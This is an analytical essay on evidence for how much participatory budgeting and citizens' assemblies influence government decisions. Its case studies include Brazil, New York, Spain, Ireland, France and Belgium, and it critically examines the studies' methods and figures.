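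Both teams controlled for the mayor's party, which helps somewhat. About half of the participatory budgets from the mid-1990s onwards were in municipalities that the Workers' Party did not govern, and many Workers' Party mayors did not adopt one. But Gonçalves explains that the Workers' Party mayors who did not adopt the process typically had no money for new investment, because debt and wages took it all, or had to govern in coalition with other parties. Those who did adopt it were therefore more often the ones with money to invest and no coalition partners, and they could have built more sewers even without participatory budgeting.

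Touchton and Wampler also estimated the outcomes for each combination of party and process.

| City | Health and sanitation spending per person per year | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | R$192 | 29 |
| Workers' Party mayor only | R$234 | 27 |
| Participatory budgeting only | R$275 | 26 |
| Both | R$812 | 23 |

The spending figures are hard to reconcile with an average effect of 6%, since cities with participatory budgeting but no Workers' Party mayor spend 43% more than cities with neither. The size of the jump in cities with both is also suspicious, because residents' meetings are unlikely to triple health spending by themselves. Touchton and Wampler mention that Workers' Party mayors may have had better access to federal money while their party held the presidency. The infant mortality estimates are more plausible and nearly additive, with 2 fewer deaths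 in cities with a Workers' Party mayor, 3 fewer in cities with participatory budgeting and 6 fewer in cities with both.

Participatory budgeting probably shifted some money towards sanitation and health in Brazil, since the increase appears in several different comparisons. It is unclear how much of the effect came from residents and how much from the mayors who invited them to take part. This is the most important question for a city considering the same process under a reluctant mayor.

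### The dispute over New York

New York's records allow a closer comparison, because participating and non-participating districts are in the same city and every council member gets the same amount. Each of the 51 members has $5 million a year to spend at their discretion on capital projects in the district, such as a school gym or a playground. Members who take part put 20% to 50% of it to a vote, so residents decide how to spend $1 million to $2.5 million. The member allocates the remaining $2.5 million to $4 million after seeing the result.

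Members allocate the rest of their money after residents vote, so the winning projects are a poor guide to residents' influence. Suppose a member with $5 million would have spent $1.5 million of it on schools without a vote. Residents are given $1 million to allocate and spend it all on schools, and the member then puts only $500,000 of the remaining $4 million into schools. The city funds every winning project, but schools still get $1.5 million. To find out whether residents changed priorities, one has to look at all $5 million.

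Two studies of spending records reached opposite conclusions. *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?* (Calabrese, Williams and Gupta, 2020) found that New York City council members who adopted the process funded more projects, at a smaller average cost, but did not move money between categories such as parks and health. The paper concludes that members kept control and used their funds more efficiently for political ends. More and smaller projects would suit a member who wants to please as many groups as possible, which is a form of patronage. But the paper acknowledges that the pattern may also result from the typical $1 million limit, since funding several projects within it means choosing small ones.

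Hagelskamp, Silliman and colleagues (2020), in *Shifting priorities with participatory budgeting*, used district records from 2009 to 2018 and did find shifts. In a summary of the work, Hagelskamp and Schleifer give the average changes per district per year after adoption:

| Category | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Schools | About +$300,000 |
| Public housing | About +$250,000 |
| Streets and traffic | About +$100,000 |
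| Parks and recreation | Almost −$350,000 |
| Housing preservation and development | About −$200,000 |

The increase for schools equals 6% of a member's $5 million, or between 12% and 30% of what residents decide.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams counted housing. Hagelskamp and colleagues separated public housing, which is for the city's poorest tenants, from housing preservation and development, which covers affordable housing for people on low to middle incomes and is paid to a different agency. Calabrese and colleagues merged the two. Combining a $250,000 increase for public housing with a $200,000 decrease for preservation and development leaves a net increase of $50,000, or 1% of a member's funds, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation in a district's spending. The same records therefore support both "no effect on housing" and "a substantial move towards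 the poorest tenants".

Keeping the categories separate makes more sense if the question is who benefits, but a researcher who tests more and finer categories is more likely to find a difference by chance. The housing categories also can't explain why the teams disagree about schools and parks. Hagelskamp and Schleifer point to their extra year of data and finer categories. The extra year may matter a good deal, since the number of participating districts grew from 4 to 31 over the six years they studied. New York also has a version of the Brazilian problem, because members choose whether to take part, and a member who cares more about schools than parks might be keener on the process to begin with.

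In confidential interviews, some members said the ballot had inspired them to fund more of the kinds of projects residents liked. Others used their remaining money to counterbalance the vote. The average shift combines both reactions, so residents may have had a lot of influence in some districts and almost none in others.

### Schools that narrowly won or lost

A better comparison is between schools that narrowly won funding and schools that narrowly lost, because it avoids the question of which members take part. Residents of a participating district can vote for up to five projects, and the member funds the most popular ones in order until the money runs out. Projects just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same support, so which of them gets funded is close to chance. *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools* (Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina, 2021) uses this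 comparison. A conference version, *The Impacts of Capital Spending on School Budgets and Student Achievement* (2019), describes votes from 2015 to 2017 on projects that cost about $300,000 on average, including bathrooms, laptops and air conditioning.

Winning the residents' vote increased the money a school received from council members. This is close to Dahl's test, because the schools that narrowly lost show what similar schools received without residents' backing. If council members had funded the losing schools by another route, winning would have made no difference, so residents had real influence over which schools got money. The comparison cannot show whether schools as a group gained at the expense of parks, so it leaves the main dispute open.

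Rothbart and colleagues found no evidence that the money improved the schools' finances or performance, and they warn that it may interfere with school budgeting. A new bathroom is unlikely to raise test scores, and residents may have chosen one simply because they wanted a working bathroom, so the lack of an effect on performance is weak evidence that they chose badly.

Schools have remained popular. Public school projects account for about $15.2 million (62%) of the $24.6 million in winning projects that the New York City Council (2026) lists for the April 2026 vote. In the early years residents often voted for security cameras in public housing, which made some tenants feel safer and others feel watched, but in 2026 the only winning item at a public housing complex was an $18,000 youth theatre programme. Council members can still fund public housing from the money they keep, but the shift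 that Hagelskamp and colleagues measured up to 2018 may not have lasted.

### How much of the budget residents decide

The 22 districts that took part in 2026 put almost $25 million to the vote, an average of about $1.1 million each. If all 51 council members still have $5 million each in discretionary capital, the $25 million is about a tenth of their combined total. The New York City Comptroller puts the city's adopted budget for the same fiscal year, 2027, at $125.84 billion. Residents decided on a sum equal to 0.02% of that. New York budgets for construction separately from its running costs, so this percentage shows scale and is not an exact share, but the sum would be small compared with any reasonable denominator.

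The sum has also been shrinking while more people vote on it, as a comparison with earlier New York City Council announcements (2023, 2025) shows.

| Vote held in | Districts | Money | Voters | Money per voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 29 | Nearly $32 million | More than 60,000 | About $530 |
| 2025 | 24 | $30 million | More than 93,000 | About $320 |
| 2026 | 22 | Almost $25 million | Nearly 130,000 | About $190 |

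Turnout roughly doubled in three years, while the money and the number of districts both fell by more than a fifth.

Council members decide how much money to offer and can later change the amount. The local news site East Side Feed reported that Julie Menin, now the Council's Speaker, once pledged up to $1 million, then gave $2.75 million after a record turnout, and that the money paid for the top seven proposals. Residents benefited, but it was Menin who decided to nearly triple the fund.

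In 2018, New Yorkers tried to make participatory budgeting less dependent on officials' goodwill by approving a ballot measure that called for it in every council district (Chalkbeat, 2018). Eight years later, fewer than half of the districts took part. The measure also provided for binding allocations to a separate programme run by the mayor, according to *Towards a "PB+"* (Su, 2026), a memo that urges the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to expand the process. The city's budget office repeatedly answered that whether to prioritise the process was "up to the Mayor", and the previous mayor, Eric Adams, chose not to.

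Brazilian programmes were much larger at their height. They usually allocated 5% to 15% of a municipality's total budget, and in some places all new capital spending (Wampler and Touchton, 2014, *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened*). Results seem to depend on how much money is allocated. Cities that allocated more per resident through the process built more projects and saw larger falls in infant mortality, according to a working paper by the same two researchers, summarised in the Open Government Partnership's *Participatory Budgeting*. Blumenau set aside very little, and its residents got minor repairs to existing schools and clinics.

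Porto Alegre has brought participatory budgeting back on a small scale. In its 2025 budget proposal, the city government (Prefeitura de Porto Alegre) reserved R$20 million for residents' demands, twice as much as when it created the reserve three years earlier. The city's total budget was R$12.36 billion, according to the city legislature (Câmara Municipal), so the reserve came to 0.16% of the total. Members of the legislature had R$58.7 million for amendments that the mayor must carry out, almost three times as much as residents had.

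São Paulo asks residents for suggestions but does not give them a fund to allocate. The Prefeitura de São Paulo (2026) describes its yearly Citizen Budget as a way to include residents' suggestions when drafting the city budget. According to a Prefeitura presentation on the 2027 cycle, city departments assess each proposal for technical, legal and financial feasibility after residents have set their priorities. Some screening is unavoidable, but it lets the departments judge which proposals the city can afford.

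A small fund can still affect larger ones. Su reports that New York's votes drew so much attention to school bathrooms that the education department raised its allocation for them in 2014–15 from $70 million to $140 million. In one Brooklyn district, residents voted to put $250,000 towards a $15 million project to make a subway station accessible. The ballot described the sum as a down payment to put pressure on the transit authority, which provided the rest.

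If the votes caused those decisions, residents influenced far more money through publicity than through the ballot. The $70 million increase for bathrooms alone is nearly three times what all the districts put to the vote in 2026. But the evidence that they did is an advocate's account, and the education department might have had other reasons to act. Su herself writes that neither the Council's programme nor the mayor's has been adequately evaluated.

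Su reports that city agencies have sometimes used participatory budgeting to make up for cuts in their own budgets. A school that needs new toilets then has to compete for votes to get something the city would once have funded routinely. In the 2026 vote, seven of the winning projects were school bathrooms, costing $2.9 million in total.

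## What became of proposals in large samples

Spending records show where a city's money went, but not what happened to each proposal residents made. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018), the most thorough attempt to find out, followed hundreds of proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities and checked several years later whether the authorities had carried them out.

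### How the Spanish study worked

Spain has no complete list of participatory processes, so the researchers started from two datasets covering Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. Of the 809 processes in these datasets, 403 produced proposals and took place between the local elections of 2007 and 2011. The researchers grouped these 403 by region, size of municipality, type of process and the municipality's experience with participation, then drew cases at random within the groups. The final sample had 8 participatory budgets, 14 strategic plans on subjects such as education or the environment, 8 permanent bodies (mostly advisory councils) and 9 temporary processes such as one-off consultations.

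Some of these processes had produced more than 100 proposals, so the researchers took at most 20 from each to keep a few long lists from dominating the results. This gave them a sample of 611 proposals. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith (2016) report in *Tracing the Impact of Proposals from Participatory Processes* that three doctoral students spent about six months in 2014 reading official documents, press reports and participants' blogs, and held 162 interviews with 181 people. Local officials made up 43% of interviewees, and opposition politicians and participants made up about 17% each.

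The team recorded what each municipality did, regardless of what it had promised. A proposal scored 1 if the municipality carried it out without significant changes, 0.5 if it did so partly or in an altered form, and 0 if it rejected the proposal or never acted on it. The middle category is very broad. It includes infrastructure that a town built in a quite different area, and an activity that residents wanted on weekdays but the town ran only at weekends. In 41 cases the changes were so large that it was debatable whether the result resembled the original proposal at all.

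The researchers learned the fate of 589 of the 611 proposals and considered the information reliable for 555 of them. The paper's main count of 571 also includes 16 proposals with reliable records but no known fate. Municipalities fully carried out 36% of the 555, partially carried out about 32%, and rejected about 32%.

### Which proposals succeeded

To find out what separated the successes from the failures, Font and colleagues used a multilevel ordered logistic regression. "Ordered" means that the model treats the three outcomes as a ranking from worst to best. "Multilevel" means that it allows for proposals from the same process having something in common, since 20 proposals from one well-run process are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. In simplified form, the model is:

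log odds that proposal i from process j does better than k = β × P(i,j) + γ × Z(j) + u(j) − c(k)

Here k is either "rejected" or "partly carried out", and c(k) is the threshold a proposal must pass to do better than k. P stands for features of the proposal, such as its cost, and Z for features of the process and the municipality. u(j) covers anything else that makes all the proposals from one process do better or worse. The largest coefficient, about 1.6, is for strong support from both the governing politicians and the responsible officials. Such support multiplies the odds of a better outcome by about five (e to the power 1.6), compared with an otherwise similar proposal without it.

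The model uses 540 of the proposals. Where the cost of a proposal was unknown, the researchers estimated it from features of the municipality and the process, and leaving those proposals out did not change the results. The model gives these predicted chances:

| Kind of proposal | Rejected | Partly carried out or changed | Fully carried out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians and officials both support it | 20% | 34% | 46% |
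| Only one group does, or neither | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Low cost | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| High cost | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Outside funding available | 21% | 31% | 49% |
| No outside funding | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Fits existing policy | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 34% | 26% |
| From a participatory budget | 19% | 30% | 51% |
| From another type of process | 36% | 34% | 30% |

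The results show that the authorities cherry-picked, doing far more for proposals that they liked, that cost them little and that fitted what they were already doing. The paper describes the 17% as the chance of success for proposals that run against the administration's interests, but the category also includes proposals that either the politicians or the officials strongly supported. The chance for a proposal that both opposed is probably lower.

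Font and colleagues found that the size and wealth of the municipality, its experience of participation and the ideology of its governing party made no detectable difference. With only 25 municipalities, their study could easily have missed moderate effects. Proposals from higher-quality processes, with facilitators, outside consultants and good information, had a 45% chance of full implementation, against 24% for processes with none of these. They suggest that an authority that invests in a process is also more committed to acting on the results.

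They give two reasons for the better record of participatory budgets. The authority has already set money aside for residents to allocate, and selected participants often monitor the work afterwards. A scheme in the Madrid region, one of the eight cases, supports the first reason. It collected residents' suggestions for the municipal budget, and the municipality fully carried out only 20% of the sampled proposals and rejected 65%. In the other seven cases, the share fully carried out ranged from 42% to 100%. The Madrid scheme is a single case with 20 proposals, but it fits the idea that reserving money for residents matters more than calling something a participatory budget.

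When municipalities rejected or substantially changed a proposal, they usually gave no public explanation. There is no sign that a duty to respond led authorities to do more of what residents asked. *The effects of economic crises on participatory democracy* (Alarcón, Galais and colleagues, 2018) analysed 501 proposals from the same project and found that implementation was slightly lower where the authority had a stronger obligation to respond. This is weak evidence, because the obligation varied only between 34 processes and was not the subject of the study. It also doesn't show whether the explanations were worth having for their own sake.

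### From adoption to influence

Suppose a town's residents make 100 proposals and the authority carries out 36, the Spanish average. If it would have carried out 30 of those anyway, the residents' influence can account for at most 6. Some of the 6 might be due to something else, such as a new grant or a campaign by a local business. Averaged over all 100 proposals, the residents' influence in Dahl's sense is therefore at most 0.36 − 0.30, or 0.06. Suppose a second town carries out only 12 of 100 proposals but had not intended to do any of them. Its residents may have had twice as much influence as the first town's, even though its adoption rate is a third as high.

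The 30 in this example is invented, and the Spanish study did not try to measure the real number. Font and colleagues do think that many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without any participation. Their figures make this plausible. They report that politicians and officials both fully agreed with 78% of the proposals. Combining this with the predicted chances, 100 proposals would produce about 36 successes among the 78 that both groups supported, and only about 4 among the other 22. (A table in the same paper implies that both groups supported 90%, which would make the imbalance even greater.)

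In an older British survey that Font and colleagues cite, only a third of local authorities felt that public participation had a significant effect on their final decisions. This measures something different from the Spanish 36%, since a council can carry out a proposal while believing that participation had nothing to do with it.

However, participants may have changed what the authority wanted. A mayor may support a proposal because residents persuaded him or her, as residents did with the planners in Denver. If so, the support of politicians and officials is partly a result of participation, and it would be wrong to subtract every proposal they supported.

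The Spanish data can't settle this, because the interviews took place three to seven years after the processes. An official who says she supported a proposal may have supported it from the start or been persuaded during the meetings. She may also have forgotten her doubts once the project turned out well, in which case hindsight explains part of the link between support and success. Telling these possibilities apart requires a record of what the authority intended before the process, like the manifesto and coalition agreement that Vrydagh used in Brussels.

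Influence is easier to detect in proposals that broke with existing policy. Interviewees judged that about 41% of the Spanish proposals did so, and the modelled chance of full implementation for these was 26%. By that estimate, about 11 in every 100 proposals both broke with existing policy and were fully implemented. Some of the 11 may already have been on a newly elected government's agenda. Participation may also have influenced less challenging proposals, for instance if residents got a planned repair done years earlier. Still, 11 seems a more sensible starting point than 36 for guessing how often participation changed what these municipalities did.

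### Brazil's national conferences

The Spanish proposals were mostly small and local, whereas Brazil's National Public Policy Conferences deal with national law. Anyone can attend the municipal meetings, where participants vote on proposals and elect delegates to state conferences. The state conferences send delegates to a national one, whose recommendations are advisory. About seven million people took part in at least one conference between 2003 and 2011.

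*The Impact of Participatory Democracy* (Pogrebinschi and Samuels, 2014) compared conference recommendations in three fields with later laws and presidential decrees. Research assistants checked whether the substance of each recommendation matched the intent of a law. On women's policy, Congress passed an average of 3.0 laws a year between the first conference in 2004 and 2010, and 1.6 of these matched a recommendation. On food and nutrition, about 1.5 of 5.2 laws a year matched a recommendation. On social assistance, only 3 of 40 laws between 1990 and 2010 did.

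These figures are shares of laws, so they can't be compared with the Spanish 36%, which is a share of proposals. The closest Brazilian equivalent is Pogrebinschi and Santos's estimate, cited in the paper, that about 26% of conference recommendations ended up in some kind of policy proposal. That is an easier test to meet than the Spanish one, because many bills never become law.

Pogrebinschi and Samuels conclude that the conferences are an important source of new national policy. But a match is weak evidence of influence when a conference can make hundreds of recommendations, some as vague as adopting the "solidary economy" as a development strategy. Vrydagh criticises this kind of text matching in general as unreliable and inconsistent between studies. Congress also passed about three laws a year on women's policy throughout the period from 1990, so the conferences did not increase the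 number. They may have changed what the laws contained, or Congress may have passed much the same laws anyway.

The best evidence of influence is on food policy. The 2004 conference asked for a law creating a permanent national food security system, and Congress passed one in 2006. The government's plan for 2012 to 2015 repeated several recommendations of the 2007 conference almost word for word, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But President Lula had campaigned in 2002 on ending hunger, and members of the council that organised the 2007 conference also helped to draft the plan. The conferences may therefore have shaped how the government pursued a goal it already had.

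*Moving beyond input legitimacy* (Pogrebinschi and Ryan, 2017) compares 31 conferences from Lula's presidency to find which features led to legislation. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that successful cases share. No single feature was necessary for success, but nearly all the successful conferences had either a very large number of participants or relatively few local meetings. Pogrebinschi and Ryan take this as evidence that both mass participation and more concentrated deliberation can work.

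The topic mattered too. Every combination of features that reliably led to laws involved conferences on redistribution or the rights of disadvantaged groups, such as those on women's policy or racial equality. But these conferences less often got a large share of their recommendations into bills. One reason may be that they made more recommendations, 58 on average compared with 32 for other topics, and a longer list makes cherry-picking easier. The Spanish data show a similar but weak pattern, with less implementation where a process produced more proposals.

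Pogrebinschi and Ryan suggest that redistributive proposals became law more easily because Lula's coalition favoured social policy. If that is right, success in Brazil, much as in Spain, depended on what the people in power already wanted. They acknowledge that the conferences might only have legitimised decisions made elsewhere. Missing data also forced them to leave out 29 of 60 conferences, and the combinations they identified account for less than half of the success they measured.

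Repeating the Spanish exercise across many countries would be useful. But Font and colleagues point out that case records like those in Participedia, a crowdsourced database of participatory processes, rarely include what happened to individual proposals, so a researcher would have to do most of the fieldwork again.

### Popular proposals in Barcelona

Online platforms make proposals easier to trace because they store each one with its status. In the master's thesis *Bridging Digital Politics and Local Action*, Miezejeski (2025) analysed 31,775 proposals on Decidim, the Barcelona city government's participation platform. Proposals were more likely to be accepted if they had more supporters, had more comments or were mentioned at a meeting. Among roughly 8,000 accepted proposals, however, the number of supporters and comments had no detectable effect on how much progress the city had made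 in carrying them out. Those mentioned at a meeting had made slightly less progress.

Public support thus seems to have helped proposals get accepted but not to have helped them get built. Counting acceptances alone would overestimate what that support achieved. The effect on acceptance is also less certain than it looks, because Miezejeski counted unreviewed proposals as failures. If staff read the popular proposals first, popularity would appear to increase acceptance even if it had no effect on their judgement.

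### What tracking proposals leaves out

Counting proposals gives each one the same weight. One Spanish strategic plan included finishing the reconstruction of a historic castle and creating a walking trail from it. A municipality that created the trail but abandoned the castle would score 50% on these two proposals. The exact costs that the researchers could find for proposals ranged from nothing to €17 million.

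Tracking proposals can also miss influence. If a council drops an unpopular road scheme because it expects an angry meeting, there is no proposal to track. Strategic plans may take more than seven years to carry out, so some of the Spanish proposals counted as "rejected" could just be delayed.

Other gaps probably make participation look more effective than it is. Badly run processes are less likely to leave records online, and their organisers have less reason to answer researchers' calls. Of the 48 eligible processes that the Spanish team approached, 9 dropped out because the municipality did not cooperate, usually by never replying. Proposals can also disappear before anyone counts them. Some processes produced a separate list at each stage, and organisers were often not accountable to participants when they merged these into a final document. A proposal they left out at this point would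 not appear in the data as a rejection.

The most serious gap in adoption rates is that they omit proposals residents never made because the agenda excluded those ideas. A council that let residents choose only among projects it had already approved could reach an adoption rate of 100%.

Alarcón and colleagues compared proposals made in Spain before 2009 with those from 2010 and 2011, when the economic crisis had taken hold. The share that would cost the municipality little or nothing rose from 44% to 66%. Cheap proposals normally do better, yet the share that municipalities rejected rose from 31% to 38%. That increase could be due to chance, but the fall in implementation became statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other features of the processes and municipalities.

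Residents may have asked for less because they knew money was short, or the authorities may have offered them only cheap options. Alarcón and colleagues could not tell which, because their data begin with the proposals that came out of each process. Finding out would require records of what organisers told residents they could ask for, and ideally a comparison with a similar town where organisers set no such limits.

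## Citizens' assemblies followed from recommendation to law

A citizens' assembly normally deals with one or two subjects and leaves a written report, so it is possible to follow its recommendations through governments, parliaments and referendums and see who changed them. The best-known assemblies differ greatly in what had to happen after they reported. In British Columbia the proposal went straight to the voters, while the European Commission is not bound by its panel's advice.

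### British Columbia's automatic referendum

In 2003 the legislature of British Columbia, a Canadian province, agreed unanimously to let randomly selected residents review how the province elects its politicians. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Terms of Reference and Duties of the Chair* required the members to recommend either keeping the current system or adopting another. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, if they chose another system, the question would go to a referendum without passing through the government.

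In their December 2004 report, the 160 members proposed the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, so that parties win seats roughly in proportion to their support. In the May 2005 referendum, 57.7% voted for it. But the Liberal government had set a threshold of 60%, according to Participedia, so the old system stayed. In a second provincial referendum on the same proposal in 2009, support fell to 39%.

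There would probably have been no referendum on this system without the assembly, because any party in government has won under the existing rules and has little reason to change them. The assembly therefore greatly influenced the question on the ballot, but it did not change how British Columbia elects its legislature.

The government had given up control of the referendum question but still set the threshold for passing it. Under a simple majority rule, the province would have changed its voting system in 2005. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because election rules affect every later decision and a narrow majority may not last, as the 2009 vote suggests.

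### Ireland's constitutional votes

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, after both houses of parliament have passed the amendment as a bill. An Irish assembly is therefore advisory, though the referendum that may follow it is binding. The government decides whether to hold the referendum and what it will be about.

Ireland's 2015 vote for same-sex marriage followed a convention of politicians and randomly selected citizens that began work in 2012. The coalition government had put the subject on the convention's agenda. The 2018 vote on abortion followed a citizens' assembly in which 64% of members favoured access to abortion without restriction. In the referendum, 66% voted for the amendment that made this possible. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match between the two results striking.

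Such a match is poor evidence of influence. If the members of an assembly resemble the public, their vote will resemble the public's vote even if the public has never heard of the assembly. The content of the reform is better evidence. The abortion assembly produced a detailed framework for a new law, an all-party parliamentary committee broadly endorsed it, and the government promised to legislate along those lines if the referendum passed, so voters could see what a Yes vote would mean. Glennon thinks that a public consensus for liberalising the law already existed, so Ireland might well have held a vote on abortion without the assembly, but it is less likely that the government would have offered the same law.

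In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed a citizens' assembly on gender equality. One would have extended constitutional protection to families based on "durable relationships" other than marriage. The other would have replaced a provision on women's duties in the home with one on care. The assembly's 45 recommendations included obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The parliamentary committee agreed, but the government instead proposed that the state should "strive" to support care within families.

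JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Laura Cahillane, who said opposition parties and others had warned that the wording was confusing, but the government showed little interest. Some supporters of assemblies conclude that the amendments failed because the government departed from what members had asked for.

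Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025), an exit survey of 3,557 voters, only partly supports this explanation. The most common reason for voting No to the family amendment was its vague wording, which 27% of No voters mentioned. Another 17% saw no need for change or disagreed with it. On the care amendment, 25% of No voters mentioned a lack of clarity or information, 16% saw no need for change and 12% disliked the wording. Only 8% worried that the state would take less responsibility, the complaint closest to the assembly's position.

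A clearer text would probably have won more votes, but there is little sign that a more generous one would have. The care amendment lost by 74% to 26%, so about a third of No voters would have had to switch for it to pass. The survey also reached too few No voters (66% of its sample on care), probably because they were more likely to refuse an interview. Those who refused may have had different reasons for voting No from those who took part.

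In the same survey, only 47% of voters knew that there had been a citizens' assembly on gender equality. An assembly can hardly reassure the public about a proposal if about half of voters don't know the assembly took place.

### How many of France's 149 measures survived

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after the yellow vest protests against a planned rise in the carbon tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations. The members agreed on 149 proposals over seven sessions (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020, *Convention citoyenne pour le climat*), and Macron accepted all but three.

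The government turned the other 146 into its own bills and decrees instead of putting them to parliament as the members had written them. The convention had asked, for example, for a ban on advertising that people have not chosen to see. According to a table on the convention's website (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2021), the climate bill departed from this aim to protect free enterprise and property rights. The government planned to make companies switch off illuminated advertisements between 1 and 6 a.m., and the bill gave local authorities more control over advertising. The table classes at least one of the advertising measures as "partly implemented".

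Evaluators disagree on whether that counts as success. European Alternatives, an advocacy group, found that only 15 proposals had been effectively implemented after the 2021 climate law. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, counted 18 that the government adopted "as is" and 26 that it left out entirely. The most recent evaluation, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), is more favourable.

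| Count | Implemented as proposed | Partly implemented or changed | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Alternatives | 10% | Not given | Not given |
| Carbone 4 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The counts differ partly in timing. The two lower ones cover what the government had done around the time of the climate law, while Averchenkova and colleagues set out to measure the longer-term effect, so they could include later decisions. The counts also differ in where they draw the line between a changed proposal and a failed one. The 2025 evaluation has more proposals in the top category than Carbone 4's count does, but also more in the bottom one.

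The two fuller counts nearly agree if each partly implemented proposal counts as half, as in the Spanish study of local proposals. Carbone 4's figures then give 47%, and those of Averchenkova and colleagues give 46%. Most of the public argument about whether 10% or 70% of the convention's work survived is about how to count the many partly implemented proposals.

The government was generous in counting measures as partly or fully implemented. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, from Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental organisations, lists 12 measures that the government counted this way but that were missing from the 2021 budget bill. One was a proposal to develop compostable packaging. As evidence, the government cited €80 million to help local councils deal with organic waste, which is related but is not what the members asked for.

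None of these percentages accounts for how much each measure would cut emissions. The members wanted the government to adopt the measures as a package, because they would work best together. At their final session, they voted on whether the government's decisions would bring France closer to the 40% target, and the average mark was about 2.5 out of 10, according to Natura Sciences, an environmental news site. The members were disappointed and voted before the climate law had passed, but their vote addresses the convention's task, which a count of measures does not.

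It is harder to say what France would have done without the convention. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several recommendations had not previously been part of the established political debate, which is good evidence that the members put new ideas on the agenda. They also found that the government preferred recommendations offering incentives over those imposing rules, which is a form of cherry-picking, and that it responded more to detailed ones. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study and a network that supports climate assemblies published it, so both had some interest in a positive result.

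### Belgium's duty to respond

Most assemblies dissolve after reporting, and nobody is responsible for checking what happened to their recommendations. Belgium's German-speaking Community, a region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament, tried to fix this by decree in 2019. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members chooses a topic and calls a new assembly, whose members are drawn by lot. The decree requires politicians to respond to the assembly's recommendations.

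*Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) describes three public meetings. At the first, the assembly's members present their recommendations. Four to six weeks later, members of parliament and ministers give their opinion on each and must justify any refusal. A year later, they report on what they have done. In between, the Citizens' Council can question the ministers and committees responsible.

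The researchers classified the official replies to the first two assemblies, on care and on inclusive education.

| Politicians' response | Care | Inclusive education | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported without changes | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Supported with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Supported with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| "Already exists" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Politicians supported 26 of the 45 recommendations in some form. But they supported 11 of these only with "major changes", which means that they considerably altered the aim or took the recommendation only as inspiration for something else. The other 15, a third of the total, received support in roughly the form that the members wanted. These figures record what politicians said they would support, because it was too early to check what they had carried out.

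In a related working paper, *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues define impact as citizens' ability to bring about legislation that politicians had not already passed or planned. By that standard, some of the successes show little impact. For instance, politicians fully supported adding inclusive education to teacher training because it fitted reforms already under way. The researchers could not determine whether politicians were cherry-picking recommendations.

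Many recommendations received the reply "already exists" because nobody had briefed the members on current policy. Nobody had briefed them on the Community's legal powers either, so they sometimes asked for things that only another level of government could provide. The Citizens' Council has since decided to give new members an information booklet.

The duty to respond had its clearest effect after a dispute over nurse training. The care assembly wanted more flexible training, with paid apprenticeships like those in neighbouring Germany. The government replied that it could not act without Belgium's other communities and that quality might suffer. The citizens following up this proposal met an official whom they found "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and then resigned from the Council. They did not get their training system, but politicians began to invite the Council to committee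 meetings more often, and members who took part said that they felt valued. There was no similar conflict over the second assembly, although politicians refused far more of its recommendations.

Later results look more substantial. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits the assemblies with a ban on smartphones in schools, which took effect in 2025. One assembly had proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one. However, Belgium's Flemish and French-speaking communities also restricted phones in schools in 2025 without this procedure, so the German-speaking Community might have done so anyway. The requirement that care homes set up councils of residents and relatives is a better candidate for a change the assemblies brought about. The local broadcaster BRF lists it among the results of the first assembly, whose members had asked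 for care homes to involve residents in their decisions. Politicians accepted the idea but wanted to introduce it systematically only in future projects, without reorganising existing homes.

The procedure is slow, but parliament follows it. According to its records, the sixth assembly, on teaching emotional skills in schools, submitted its recommendations in November 2024, and the full parliament adopted the final report in March 2026. Parliament has also gained some control over the agenda. The Citizens' Council took the first two topics from a public call, keeping only proposals that collected 100 signatures. A revision of the decree after five years lets parliament's leadership propose topics too, but the Council still chooses from a list of three.

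### The Paris assembly's bill

Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. It can question the city council and submit motions and draft resolutions, but the council decides whether to pass them. In July 2024 the council adopted a resolution on homelessness that the second group of members had helped to write. In *From Recommendations to Implementation*, Claudia Chwalisz describes the resolution as legislation that came from a citizens' assembly, and says that no major political body had directly adopted such a text before. She founded DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, and helped to design the ones in Paris and in the German-speaking Community.

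The "legislation" is a city resolution, which can direct the city's services and money but cannot change national law. The city executive had also chosen the topic. The members made 43 recommendations, then went through them one by one with officials and politicians, asking what was possible and by when. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* reports that 20 remained in the final text, some of which combined several earlier ones, and that the assembly approved the text unanimously.

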